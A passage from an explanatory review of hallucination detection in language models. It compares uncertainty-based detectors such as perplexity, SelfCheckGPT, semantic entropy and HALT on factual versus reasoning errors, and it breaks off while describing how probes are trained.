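# Can one hallucination detector catch both factual and reasoning errors?

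## Two kinds of error and three meanings of "one detector"

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of its output is correct, but some is fluent, plausible and wrong, and researchers call such output a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites an example in which lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that contained invented court cases. In its broad sense, "hallucination" covers any fluent output that is false, unsupported by its source, or not implied by its premises.

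A hallucination detector is a procedure that scores how likely a model's output is to be wrong. A developer might use the score to warn the reader or to send the answer to a person for checking. In *HALLUGUARD*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing methods address only one source of error, while real answers often mix several. Whether one detector can catch both false facts and bad reasoning depends on how we distinguish the two and on what counts as one detector.

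### A false premise and a false step

A factual error is a statement that contradicts the world or a source the user supplied. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a pure example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

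Factual errors can also occur in valid reasoning. Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that Maria lives in Sydney, and that Maria therefore lives in the capital of Australia. The conclusion follows from the premises but is false, because the capital is Canberra. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) makes the more general point that logically valid reasoning can lead to an incorrect conclusion when the representation of a problem omits a critical variable or constraint.

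A reasoning error is an invalid step, such as a wrong sum or a conclusion that does not follow. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) gives an example in which the user has a peach, a strawberry, a banana, a carrot, two apples and four grapes, and asks how many fruits that makes. The model lists every item with the right quantity, counts the carrot as a fruit, and then adds 1+1+1+1+2+4 to get 11. The correct sum is 10, and the right answer to the question is 9, because the carrot should be left out.

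Only the wrong sum is plainly a reasoning error, because the numbers add up to 10 whatever the world is like. People have to remember or look up that a carrot is a vegetable, so a strict reader could call the carrot mistake a factual error. Shapiro and colleagues list misclassification as a logical failure, along with arithmetic mistakes and invalid steps. The difference matters to anyone building a detector, because they can check the sum with a calculator but need a reference work to check how the carrot is classified.

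### Where researchers draw the line

Older research on tasks such as summarisation compared a model's output with a source text. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicted the source, and an "extrinsic" one added something that could not be verified from the source. This scheme does not suit chatbots that answer questions from memory, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a division between factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts about the world or makes a claim that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context, or the output's own logic. The survey's example of a logical inconsistency is a solution of 2x + 3 = 11 that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes x = 3.

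Shapiro and colleagues distinguish factual from logical hallucinations, and they too treat the invalid algebra step as a failure of faithfulness. The two schemes differ on documents. If a model is given the right passage and contradicts it, Huang and colleagues call the error a context inconsistency, which is a kind of unfaithfulness, while Shapiro and colleagues call it factual. A detector that does well on "faithfulness" in Huang and colleagues' sense might therefore have caught contradicted documents but no bad logic, so a reader comparing results has to check which tasks each detector was tested on.

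Zeng and colleagues divide hallucinations by cause. Data-driven hallucinations come from flawed, biased or incomplete knowledge learned in training. Reasoning-driven ones arise during generation, through logical inconsistency or a breakdown over many steps. Causes are harder to observe than contradictions, and one of the paper's examples shows that the cause assigned to an error may not match its form in the answer. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, so he should have $72 left. The model turns four weeks into 40 days, multiplies 3 by 40 to get 120, and finishes at $108. According to Zeng and colleagues, the wrong conversion slightly raises the data-driven signal, and the reasoning-driven part then grows and dominates. But the arithmetic after the conversion is correct, so unless converting weeks to days counts as a reasoning step, the answer contains one false statement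 and no invalid inference, like the argument about Sydney.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies wrong answers by whether they persist when the question is reworded, rather than by subject matter. It calls those that rewording corrects "semantic illusion" and those that recur under every phrasing "confabulation", and asks whether the two need different methods of detection. Factual and arithmetic errors could in principle belong to either category. If persistence turned out to affect detection more than subject matter does, the factual/reasoning split would be the wrong way to explain a detector's failures.

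### Whether a wrong sum is a hallucination at all

One can argue that reasoning mistakes are not hallucinations. In psychology, a hallucination is the perception of something that is not there, which resembles an invented court case but not a slip in addition. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines the term as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or lacks external support. An unsound proof of a true theorem would be hard to fit under that definition. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, the word means no more than "error", and a hallucination detector becomes a general predictor of correctness.

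Papers nonetheless count reasoning and calculation errors as hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman themselves list the answer 50 to "5+5x5" (it is 30) as a logical inconsistency, although they describe that type as reasoning that contradicts itself and a bare "50" contains no reasoning. *FG-PRM* (2024), which covers mathematical solutions, includes calculation error among its hallucination types, with the example "The sum of 45 and 15 is 70". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "reasoning hallucination" for output that looks valid and coherent but contains misapplied logic or unsupported inferences.

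The best argument for this usage comes from Shapiro and colleagues. When a model summarises a document, a claim is unfaithful if the document does not support it. In a mathematics problem, the premises and the rules of inference play the role of the document, so a step they do not entail corresponds to an unsupported claim in a summary. This is a persuasive way to classify the errors, because in both cases the output asserts more than the given material warrants. The argument is less persuasive about detection, because errors with the same structure can leave quite different traces. Checking a claim against a passage mostly means finding the relevant sentence and comparing meanings, while checking a step may mean redoing a calculation.

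*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) and the related *HalluWorld* (2026) try to settle the definition by making the standard of truth explicit. The first treats hallucination as an observable error about a world. As *HalluWorld* summarises the scheme, one specifies a reference world with its true states and transitions, a view function that fixes what the model can observe, and a conflict policy that determines which source wins when sources disagree. An output that contradicts the reference world is a hallucination. Because the reference world includes transitions, a wrong prediction of what happens next counts as well as a wrong report of what is there, so the definition covers at least some reasoning errors. The conflict policy can also specify how to treat a supplied document that is false. Neither the transitions nor the conflict policy determines which signal a detector should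 use.

Kalai and colleagues go furthest in treating errors together. They divide plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and analyse the whole error set with one theory. But they treat hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, as only "an important special case" of errors, and state that "not all errors are hallucinations". Spelling mistakes are one of their examples of other errors. Vempala, in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, uses the term more loosely and calls any invalid output a hallucination.

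Their central result, for a model without prompts, is an inequality:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the probability that the model generates an error. The term err_iiv is the error rate on an "Is it valid?" test, which draws from an equal mixture of valid strings and random errors and classifies a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The fraction |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid strings to errors, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that is usually small after the first stage of training. If the model's probabilities separate valid from invalid strings poorly, the model must generate errors. The inequality applies to both birthdays and sums, but it only gives a lower bound on the error rate and doesn't show how well any detector will perform.

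Kalai and colleagues also distinguish the causes of these errors. Birthdays are arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, so a model that has not seen a date cannot work it out. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1, which the researchers take as a sign that V3 is a poor model for that task. They list hard computational problems, unfamiliar prompts and false training data as further causes, and note that web search may not help with miscalculations such as letter counting. So errors that belong to one class, in their sense, can require different evidence to detect. Checking a birthday requires an outside record, whereas a letter count can be checked from the prompt alone.

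### How often each kind occurs

The question of a common detector would be much less interesting if one kind of error were very rare. Zeng and colleagues counted both kinds on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. On Natural, a collection of instruction-following tasks, they attribute 88.9% of 3,499 errors to logical missteps and 11.1% to factual inaccuracies. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they attribute 98.1% of 1,985 wrong outputs to reasoning and 1.9% to facts.

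The MATH-500 numbers do not add up. Zeng and colleagues give 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones, which leaves 20 of the 1,985 outputs without a category. Nineteen is also about 1.0% of 1,985, not the printed 1.9%. A factual count of 39 would account for every output and come near the printed percentage, so a misprint is the most likely explanation. A larger problem is that Zeng and colleagues don't name the model that made the errors or explain who sorted them. The case of John's savings looks different under two definitions, so the sorting rule could move many errors from one category to the other.

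Other counts differ. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) attributes about half of the errors on average to wrong inference and 42.0% to wrong knowledge. An error can belong to both groups, and the overlap ranges from 7.9% to 21.1%. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes logical hallucinations as "relatively rare". In one example, an agent reasoned that it had to navigate back to reach some meeting information, though nothing connected the two, and clicked the "Back" button. The study also describes such errors as harder to detect than other types because they occur only in the agent's written reasoning.

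These shares reflect the tasks and labelling rules more than language models in general. If Zeng and colleagues' percentages are even roughly right, a detector that missed every factual error in MATH-500 could still catch about 98% of the wrong outputs there, so a high score on a mathematics benchmark is evidence only of how well a detector catches reasoning errors.

### What detectors use, and how researchers score them

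Many detectors use probabilities that the language model already computes as it generates text. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 becomes about −0.1 and 0.01 becomes about −4.6, so values far below zero mark tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Many commercial services return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, and Shapiro and colleagues' detector, HALT, uses the top 20 at each position.

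A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for the token, a long list of numbers that encodes the results of the model's processing so far. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record these hidden states. Zeng and colleagues use the one for the last token at the middle layer. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct. Other detectors check the model's text against documents or recompute its steps, without using hidden states.

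AUROC, one of two measures of success that recur in this research, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold above which the user treats an output as wrong. A detector can therefore reach 1 on both factual questions and arithmetic even if the two tasks need quite different thresholds.

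Macro-F1 measures a detector's decisions at a fixed threshold. For the class of wrong outputs, precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 repeats the calculation for the class of correct outputs and averages the two results. The averaging matters when most outputs are wrong. In one group of test questions that Shapiro and colleagues use, about 80% of the answers are hallucinated. A detector that flags everything there has an F1 of 0.89 on the wrong class but 0 on the correct class, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. Five of their comparison methods score almost exactly that on this group.

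AUROC and macro-F1 do not share a scale. An AUROC of 0.5 always means the detector does no better than guessing, but the macro-F1 of a useless detector depends on the mix of outputs and on how it guesses. On the pooled benchmark of Shapiro and colleagues, always giving the same verdict yields a macro-F1 of 0.327, and weighted random guessing yields 0.507.

### Three meanings of "one detector"

In the most demanding sense, "one detector" means one set of learned weights that works unchanged on every task. To show that such a detector exists, researchers have to train it on some tasks, freeze it, and test it on a family of tasks left out of the training. For the test to be fair, they also have to choose the settings without using the new tasks, apply one threshold throughout, and report each task separately, since a pooled average can hide very poor results on one of them. Shapiro and colleagues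 come close. They train on chat, summarisation, question answering and describing data in words, and they test the same weights, with one threshold, on reasoning tasks as well. But they chose the settings and the threshold using validation examples from every group, including the reasoning groups. They also train a new detector for each language model.

A shared method is a weaker claim, in which researchers train or fit the same design again for each task. Good results on both factual and reasoning tasks are enough to support it, preferably alongside results from a task-specific detector given the same data. Such results show that the design can detect both kinds of error when it is given examples of each. They don't show how the fitted detector would do on a new kind of error, which is often what a user wants to know. Zeng and colleagues' evidence is closest to this meaning. They apply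 one formula to ten benchmarks, without any hallucination labels, and report an AUROC within each benchmark. This supports the generality of the formula, but it doesn't show that a score of, say, 0.7 means the same thing for a medical fact as for a line of algebra.

A combined system runs several detectors behind one interface and either merges their scores or chooses between them. Its evaluation should compare it with its own best component on each family of tasks, because a combination that does worse than its fact checker on facts and worse than its step checker on mathematics offers only convenience. If the system chooses which detector to use, the test has to include the answers it sends to the wrong one. Mixed answers such as the fruit count should have a separate test. Alansari and Luqman conclude from their literature review that a single approach struggles to perform well in all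 circumstances and that combinations are promising, but they ran no experiment to test this.

A combined system could succeed even if false facts and invalid steps had nothing in common inside the model, because it could check each with a separate tool, such as an encyclopedia for facts and a calculator for arithmetic. A single trained detector needs a signal that both kinds of error share, or at least a set of signals that one classifier can learn without seeing every task. Most of the scientific disagreement is about whether such a signal exists.

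## Detectors that read the model's uncertainty

Uncertainty may be a signal that factual and reasoning errors share. A model that never learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates. A model about to take a bad step in a calculation may also give substantial probability to several continuations. If both happen reliably, a detector can catch false facts and bad steps without looking up facts or redoing calculations.

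The best-known measures of uncertainty are perplexity, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. All date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still use them as baselines, so most newer results are hard to interpret without knowing them.

### Perplexity

Perplexity averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer and turns the average back into a positive number. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, write it as:

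PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t) )

T is the number of tokens in the answer, x is the prompt, and p(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model assigned to token t given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Higher perplexity means more uncertainty.

Averaging over tokens can hide a single doubtful one. Suppose an answer has four tokens, three with a probability of 0.9 and one, an invented date, with a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is about 3.4. If the same date appears in a 100-token answer whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.16, compared with 1.11 when every token has a probability of 0.9. Averaging can hide a wrong sum in the middle of a long solution in the same way.

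One remedy is to score a sentence by its least likely token. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared this method with averaging the log-probabilities of all the tokens, using 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is roughly a detector's precision averaged over every level of recall. The least likely token scored 0.875 and the average log-probability 0.832. Random guessing would score 0.730, the proportion of sentences that contained an error.

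### Asking the same question again

Manakul and colleagues proposed SelfCheckGPT, which works without probabilities. It is based on the idea that a model will mostly repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will change from one answer to the next. The user asks the model the same question 20 more times at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. A checker then compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the new answers.

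The checker can be a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For sentence r_i and sample S^n, the score is:

P(contradict | r_i, S^n) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

S_NLI(i) = (1/N) · Σ P(contradict | r_i, S^n)

Here z_c and z_e are the NLI model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment, and N is the number of samples. Alternatively, one can prompt a language model to classify whether each sample supports the sentence, scoring yes as 0, no as 1 and any other answer as 0.5. If 14 samples support a sentence and six do not, its average score is 6/20, or 0.3. On the biographies, the NLI version scored 0.925 and the prompted version 0.934, both well above what Manakul and colleagues got from token probabilities.

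Semantic entropy also compares repeated answers, but it scores the question as a whole instead of one sentence at a time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They use ten.
2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question.
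3. Compute the entropy of the clusters, SE = −Σ P(C_i) · ln P(C_i), where P(C_i) is the probability of cluster i.

The full version adds up the probabilities of the token sequences in each cluster. A discrete version, for models whose probabilities are unavailable, uses each cluster's share of the samples and performs about as well. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 nats when they all have the same meaning to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning.

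Suppose a user asks for the birth year of an obscure chemist. The model answers 1961 four times, 1963 three times, 1958 twice and 1970 once. The discrete semantic entropy is:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Now suppose the user asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. The model makes the same carrying mistake nine times and answers 398, and gets 408 once:

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

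With any threshold between the two values, the detector flags the chemist answer and passes the multiplication answer. A model that got the product right nine times and wrong once would also score 0.33, because entropy depends on the sizes of the clusters, not on which one is right.

### Errors that repeat

In the worked example, the factual error varies between samples and the arithmetic error repeats, but the reverse can also happen. A model may repeat a common misconception in every sample, or get a long multiplication wrong in a different way each time. Semantic entropy detects errors that vary between samples, so the kind of error matters only if reasoning errors repeat more often than factual ones.

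Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the same word for errors that persist.) They think systematic reasoning errors come from a different mechanism and "need to be handled separately". Their main result is an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Four of the five datasets behind that average contain factual questions, and the fifth, SVAMP, contains elementary math word problems, so the average is weak evidence of how well the method detects errors in mathematics.

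Detectors that read uncertainty struggle with factual errors that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues asked four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Part of that drop follows from the definition, since an error repeated in all 15 samples will nearly always have an entropy close to zero. But the AUROC of token probabilities, which don't depend on the samples, also fell, from a range of 0.65 to 0.86 to a range of 0.46 to 0.63. Probes on hidden states did better than either method, though they too were less accurate on self-consistent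 errors.

This problem may be worse in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted varying and self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which sampling misses, therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

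### Different words, same answer

Semantic entropy can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a high score to an answer that is right every time. Liu and colleagues include a typical school problem in which a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. One correct solution adds 3 and 4 to get 7, subtracts 7 from 16 to get 9, and doubles that to get $18. Another subtracts 3 from 16 to get 13, then subtracts 4 to get 9, and also ends at $18. The first mentions 7 eggs and the second 13, so an entailment model may well find no entailment in either direction.

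If ten correct solutions split 5/3/2 for this reason, their entropy is about 1.03 nats, three times that of the repeated multiplication mistake. If each solution falls in its own cluster, the entropy is 2.30 nats, higher than for the guessed birth year, and the detector would flag the correct answer before either of the wrong ones.

One fix is to cluster only the final answers. All ten solutions end at $18, so the entropy drops to 0. This works when the user needs only the final answer, but it ignores the steps, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out would pass. It also doesn't help with a proof, where the conclusion is known in advance. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) points out a related problem with comparing whole texts, which is that two solutions can be treated as close when they differ only in the last step, even though their answers differ.

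This problem arises even with short factual answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where some samples gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The clustering separated them, and the detector flagged a correct answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured the problem on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same content. The NLI models gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. When Hoche and colleagues replaced the NLI model with an encoder trained to recognise answers that state the same fact, the best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76. So much of the weakness lies in how the answers are compared, not in sampling itself. However, they trained the encoder on answers to factual questions,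 and comparing two derivations is harder than comparing two statements of a simple fact.

Longer answers make the problem worse. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SQuAD, a set of reading questions, and the number of clusters those answers fell into. Across five such question sets, the model's answers averaged about four words. Nguyen and colleagues note that once each sample forms its own cluster, the discrete score is the same for every question and carries no information. Ten-line solutions are much more likely than four-word answers to all fall into separate clusters.

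### Sampling methods on reasoning tasks

Muhammed and colleagues tested versions of SelfCheckGPT on the GPT-3 biographies and on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. The correlation between the NLI version's scores and the human labels fell from 0.74 on biographies to 0.05 on mathematics. For the prompted version, which used GPT-3.5 as the checker, it fell from 0.78 to 0.30.

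They conclude that these methods catch wrong solutions well but fail to recognise correct ones, but the results look different when compared with the base rate. About 86% of the AIME solutions contained an error, so random guessing would score about 0.86 on AUC-PR for wrong solutions and 0.14 for correct ones. The NLI version scored 0.876 and 0.175, hardly better than guessing at either task. Its high score on wrong solutions comes almost entirely from how many there were. The prompted version scored 0.957 and 0.570, clearly better than guessing at both tasks.

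On AIME, the checkers judged whole solutions against four other samples, while on biographies they judged single sentences against 20. Some of the drop may come from these differences rather than from mathematics.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a broader test using CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense), GSM8K (school word problems with numerical answers) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues adapted the last method in the table for this purpose.

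| Model | Method | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| | Boundary distance | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
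| | Boundary distance | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

*AUROC on three reasoning benchmarks, from Liu and colleagues.*

Semantic entropy does worse than perplexity in all six comparisons, although it takes several times as much compute. That fits the problem with differently worded solutions. SelfCheckGPT's results are more mixed, since it beats perplexity on GSM8K with both models. Liu and colleagues say that sampling methods are less effective on reasoning than on the short questions they were designed for. They did not test the sampling methods on short questions themselves, so this claim depends on comparing their results with those other researchers got from other models.

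Liu and colleagues also used only three samples, at a temperature of 0.5. With three samples, the discrete version of semantic entropy is very coarse, because it can take only three values (0, 0.64 and 1.10). In their test on AQuA, more samples barely changed SelfCheckGPT's AUROC, which was 0.660 with three samples, 0.655 with five and 0.665 with ten. They report no such test for semantic entropy, so ten samples might have narrowed its gap.

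Their own method reads uncertainty from a single answer. A model picks its next token by comparing its last hidden state z with a weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest total wins, so each token has a region of the space in which it is the winner. Liu and colleagues estimate how far z lies from the region of another token c:

D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

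Here ĉ is the winning token, and w and b are each token's weights and offset. The method rescales these distances and averages them over the alternatives and the whole answer. A small average means that slight changes to the hidden states would have produced different tokens.

The method needs no labels and also works on some factual questions. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, it had an AUROC of 0.678 with the Llama model, against 0.638 for perplexity. Using every alternative token and no task-specific fitting, it scored 0.682 on CSQA and 0.756 on GSM8K. This is decent evidence that one method can detect both kinds of error, though only modestly well. Liu and colleagues add that its advantage can shrink on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

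### How HALT reads a whole answer

HALT, the detector by Shapiro and colleagues, uses the whole sequence of token log-probabilities because an average discards their order. Two answers can have the same perplexity even if one is mildly uncertain throughout and the other is briefly very uncertain around an invented name. For an answer of T tokens, HALT takes a table with T rows and 20 columns and treats it as a time series. Each row holds the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its most likely alternatives.

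It adds five computed features to each row:

- **Average log-probability:** the mean of the 20 values.
- **Rank:** the position of the chosen token among the alternatives, with 0 for the model's first choice.
- **Overall entropy:** −Σ p̃ ln p̃, where p̃ are the 20 probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.
- **Alternatives entropy:** the same formula without the chosen token, again after rescaling. It is high when many rivals are about equally likely and low when one rival stands out.
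- **Change in decision entropy:** H(p_t) − H(p_t−1), where p_t is the rescaled probability of the chosen token at position t and H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). A large positive value marks a sudden move from certainty to doubt.

HALT feeds the 25 numbers per token into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and learns what to keep in a running summary. The network has five layers and processes the answer in both directions, since a false name or a bad step may become recognisable only from what follows. HALT then averages the network's output vectors at the 15% of positions where they are largest, and converts the result into a probability that the answer is wrong. The network has about five million parameters, and training takes 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

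The order of the uncertainty values seems to matter. In Shapiro and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1-8B, the full network scored a pooled macro-F1 of 0.670, a version that read only forwards scored 0.600, and the best classifier that used only summary statistics of the answer scored 0.430. Answer length does not explain the result, since on its own it predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT.

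### HALT's results by task

Shapiro and colleagues test HALT on HUB, a benchmark they built by sorting labelled answers from older datasets into ten groups. They train HALT on about 60,000 answers from four groups and use the other six, five of which they class as reasoning, only for validation and testing.

Shapiro and colleagues compare HALT with two detectors that read the text of the answer. Lettuce is a classifier with 150 million parameters that other researchers trained to mark passages a source does not support. Text-ModernBERT has the same architecture, but Shapiro and colleagues trained it on HALT's training data, which makes it the fairer comparison. The table also includes the alternatives entropy, averaged over the answer, as an example of a simple score.

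| Group | In HALT's training? | Alternatives entropy | Lettuce | Text-ModernBERT | HALT (Llama 3.1-8B) | HALT (Qwen 2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | 0.365 | 0.415 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Data-to-text | Yes | 0.392 | 0.834 | 0.601 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Question answering | Yes | 0.434 | 0.773 | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.688 |
| Summarisation | Yes | 0.330 | 0.597 | 0.596 | 0.669 | 0.708 |
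| World knowledge | No | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.528 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Algorithmic | No | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.431 | 0.768 | 0.327 |
| Code | No | 0.667 | 0.381 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.397 |
| Commonsense | No | 0.343 | 0.411 | 0.534 | 0.567 | 0.413 |
| Mathematical | No | 0.616 | 0.418 | 0.541 | 0.727 | 0.629 |
| Symbolic | No | 0.246 | 0.334 | 0.586 | 0.654 | 0.498 |
| All answers pooled | | 0.429 | 0.640 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.627 |

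*Macro-F1 on HUB, from Shapiro and colleagues.*

The Llama version is the strongest evidence so far that a single model trained on factual and source-based tasks can also catch reasoning errors. It scores 0.727 on mathematics without any mathematics in its training data, and it beats Text-ModernBERT in every group outside the training set. Lettuce still scores higher on data-to-text and question answering, the kinds of task it was built for.

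Code is the exception. HALT scores 0.477 there, not far above the 0.381 that a detector would get by flagging every answer, while the alternatives entropy scores 0.667. The log-probabilities evidently contain information that separates good code from bad, but HALT fails to use it. HALT may rank the code answers poorly, or its threshold may suit the other groups better. AUROC by group would distinguish these explanations, but Shapiro and colleagues do not report it. The alternatives entropy is not a general detector either, since it does no better than flagging everything on algorithmic and symbolic tasks.

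The test groups are less varied than their names suggest. All 250 algorithmic test questions come from one object-counting puzzle, the source of the fruit example. Two thirds of the commonsense questions come from AmbigNQ and HotpotQA, whose questions are mostly factual, although those in HotpotQA require the model to combine facts. A detector may therefore score well on "commonsense reasoning" largely by catching factual errors.

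### How general HALT is

Using the six extra groups in validation probably makes the test only slightly less clean. Those groups supply 1,109 of the 7,342 validation examples (15%), and within each reasoning group the validation and test questions come from different datasets. World knowledge is the least reliable case, with only 12 correct answers among its validation examples.

The Qwen version scores a macro-F1 of 0.327 on algorithmic tasks, compared with 0.768 for the Llama version, even though the two share a design and training data and take their log-probabilities from models of similar size. About a third of the answers to these tasks are wrong, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.40. Text-ModernBERT, which uses only the text, beats the Qwen version in four of the five reasoning groups.

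Shapiro and colleagues also trained HALT on six other models, ranging from 360 million to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the ten groups, Text-ModernBERT scores 0.559. HALT clearly beats that with Llama 3.1-8B (0.630) and Llama 3.1-70B (0.595), but scores between 0.526 and 0.560 with the remaining six models. The researchers tuned the settings on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and did only a light search of settings for Qwen, so they reasonably call the other results conservative. Until someone tunes HALT properly for another model family, though, the evidence that it beats a text classifier on reasoning comes mostly from Llama 3.1.

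A detector trained on one model's log-probabilities performs poorly on another's. When the Llama version is run on Qwen's log-probabilities, its pooled macro-F1 falls from 0.670 to 0.540. The Qwen version falls from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's, which is about the score of weighted random guessing. Models differ in how sharply they concentrate probability and in how that concentration changes around an error, and HALT evidently learns these model-specific patterns as well as those common to all models.

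Finally, Llama and Qwen scored answers in HUB that they did not write. The researchers fed each answer to the model token by token and recorded the probability it gave each token, a procedure known as teacher forcing. A token can then get a low probability because it is wrong or because the model would have phrased the answer differently. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B instead of GPT-3 to score GPT-3's biographies in 2023, the AUC-PR of the average log-probability dropped from 0.832 to 0.754, close to the 0.730 of guessing. They blamed the models' different writing styles. Shapiro and colleagues reply that the answers in HUB are not especially unusual for the scoring model, since only about 2% of the tokens fall outside its 19 most likely choices. They also point out that people often need to check text from a model they do not control.

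On answers that Llama 3.1-8B wrote itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on CoQA (questions within a conversation) and 0.59 on XSUM (news summaries). The cited figures for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version on the same sets are 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68, so neither method is better on all three. HALT scored 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.66 on a set of questions about films. None of these five sets tests mathematics, code or formal logic, so it is still unknown how well HALT catches a model's reasoning errors in its own answers.

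## Why a probe trained on facts can fail on reasoning

HALT uses log-probabilities, which come at the end of the model's calculation. Hidden states are intermediate results, and they may contain signs of an error even when the final probabilities indicate high confidence. Tan and colleagues' results partly support this, since their probes beat both sampling and token probabilities on errors that the model repeated every time.

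Transfer is how well a probe trained on one task works on another. Most experiments so far have found poor transfer from facts to multi-step reasoning, but researchers disagree about why. If every kind of wrong answer changed the hidden states in the same way, researchers could train a probe on trivia, where answers are easy to check, and then use it on mathematics.

### How researchers train a probe

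The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Ask a language model many questions with known answers.
2. Label each of its answers as right or wrong.
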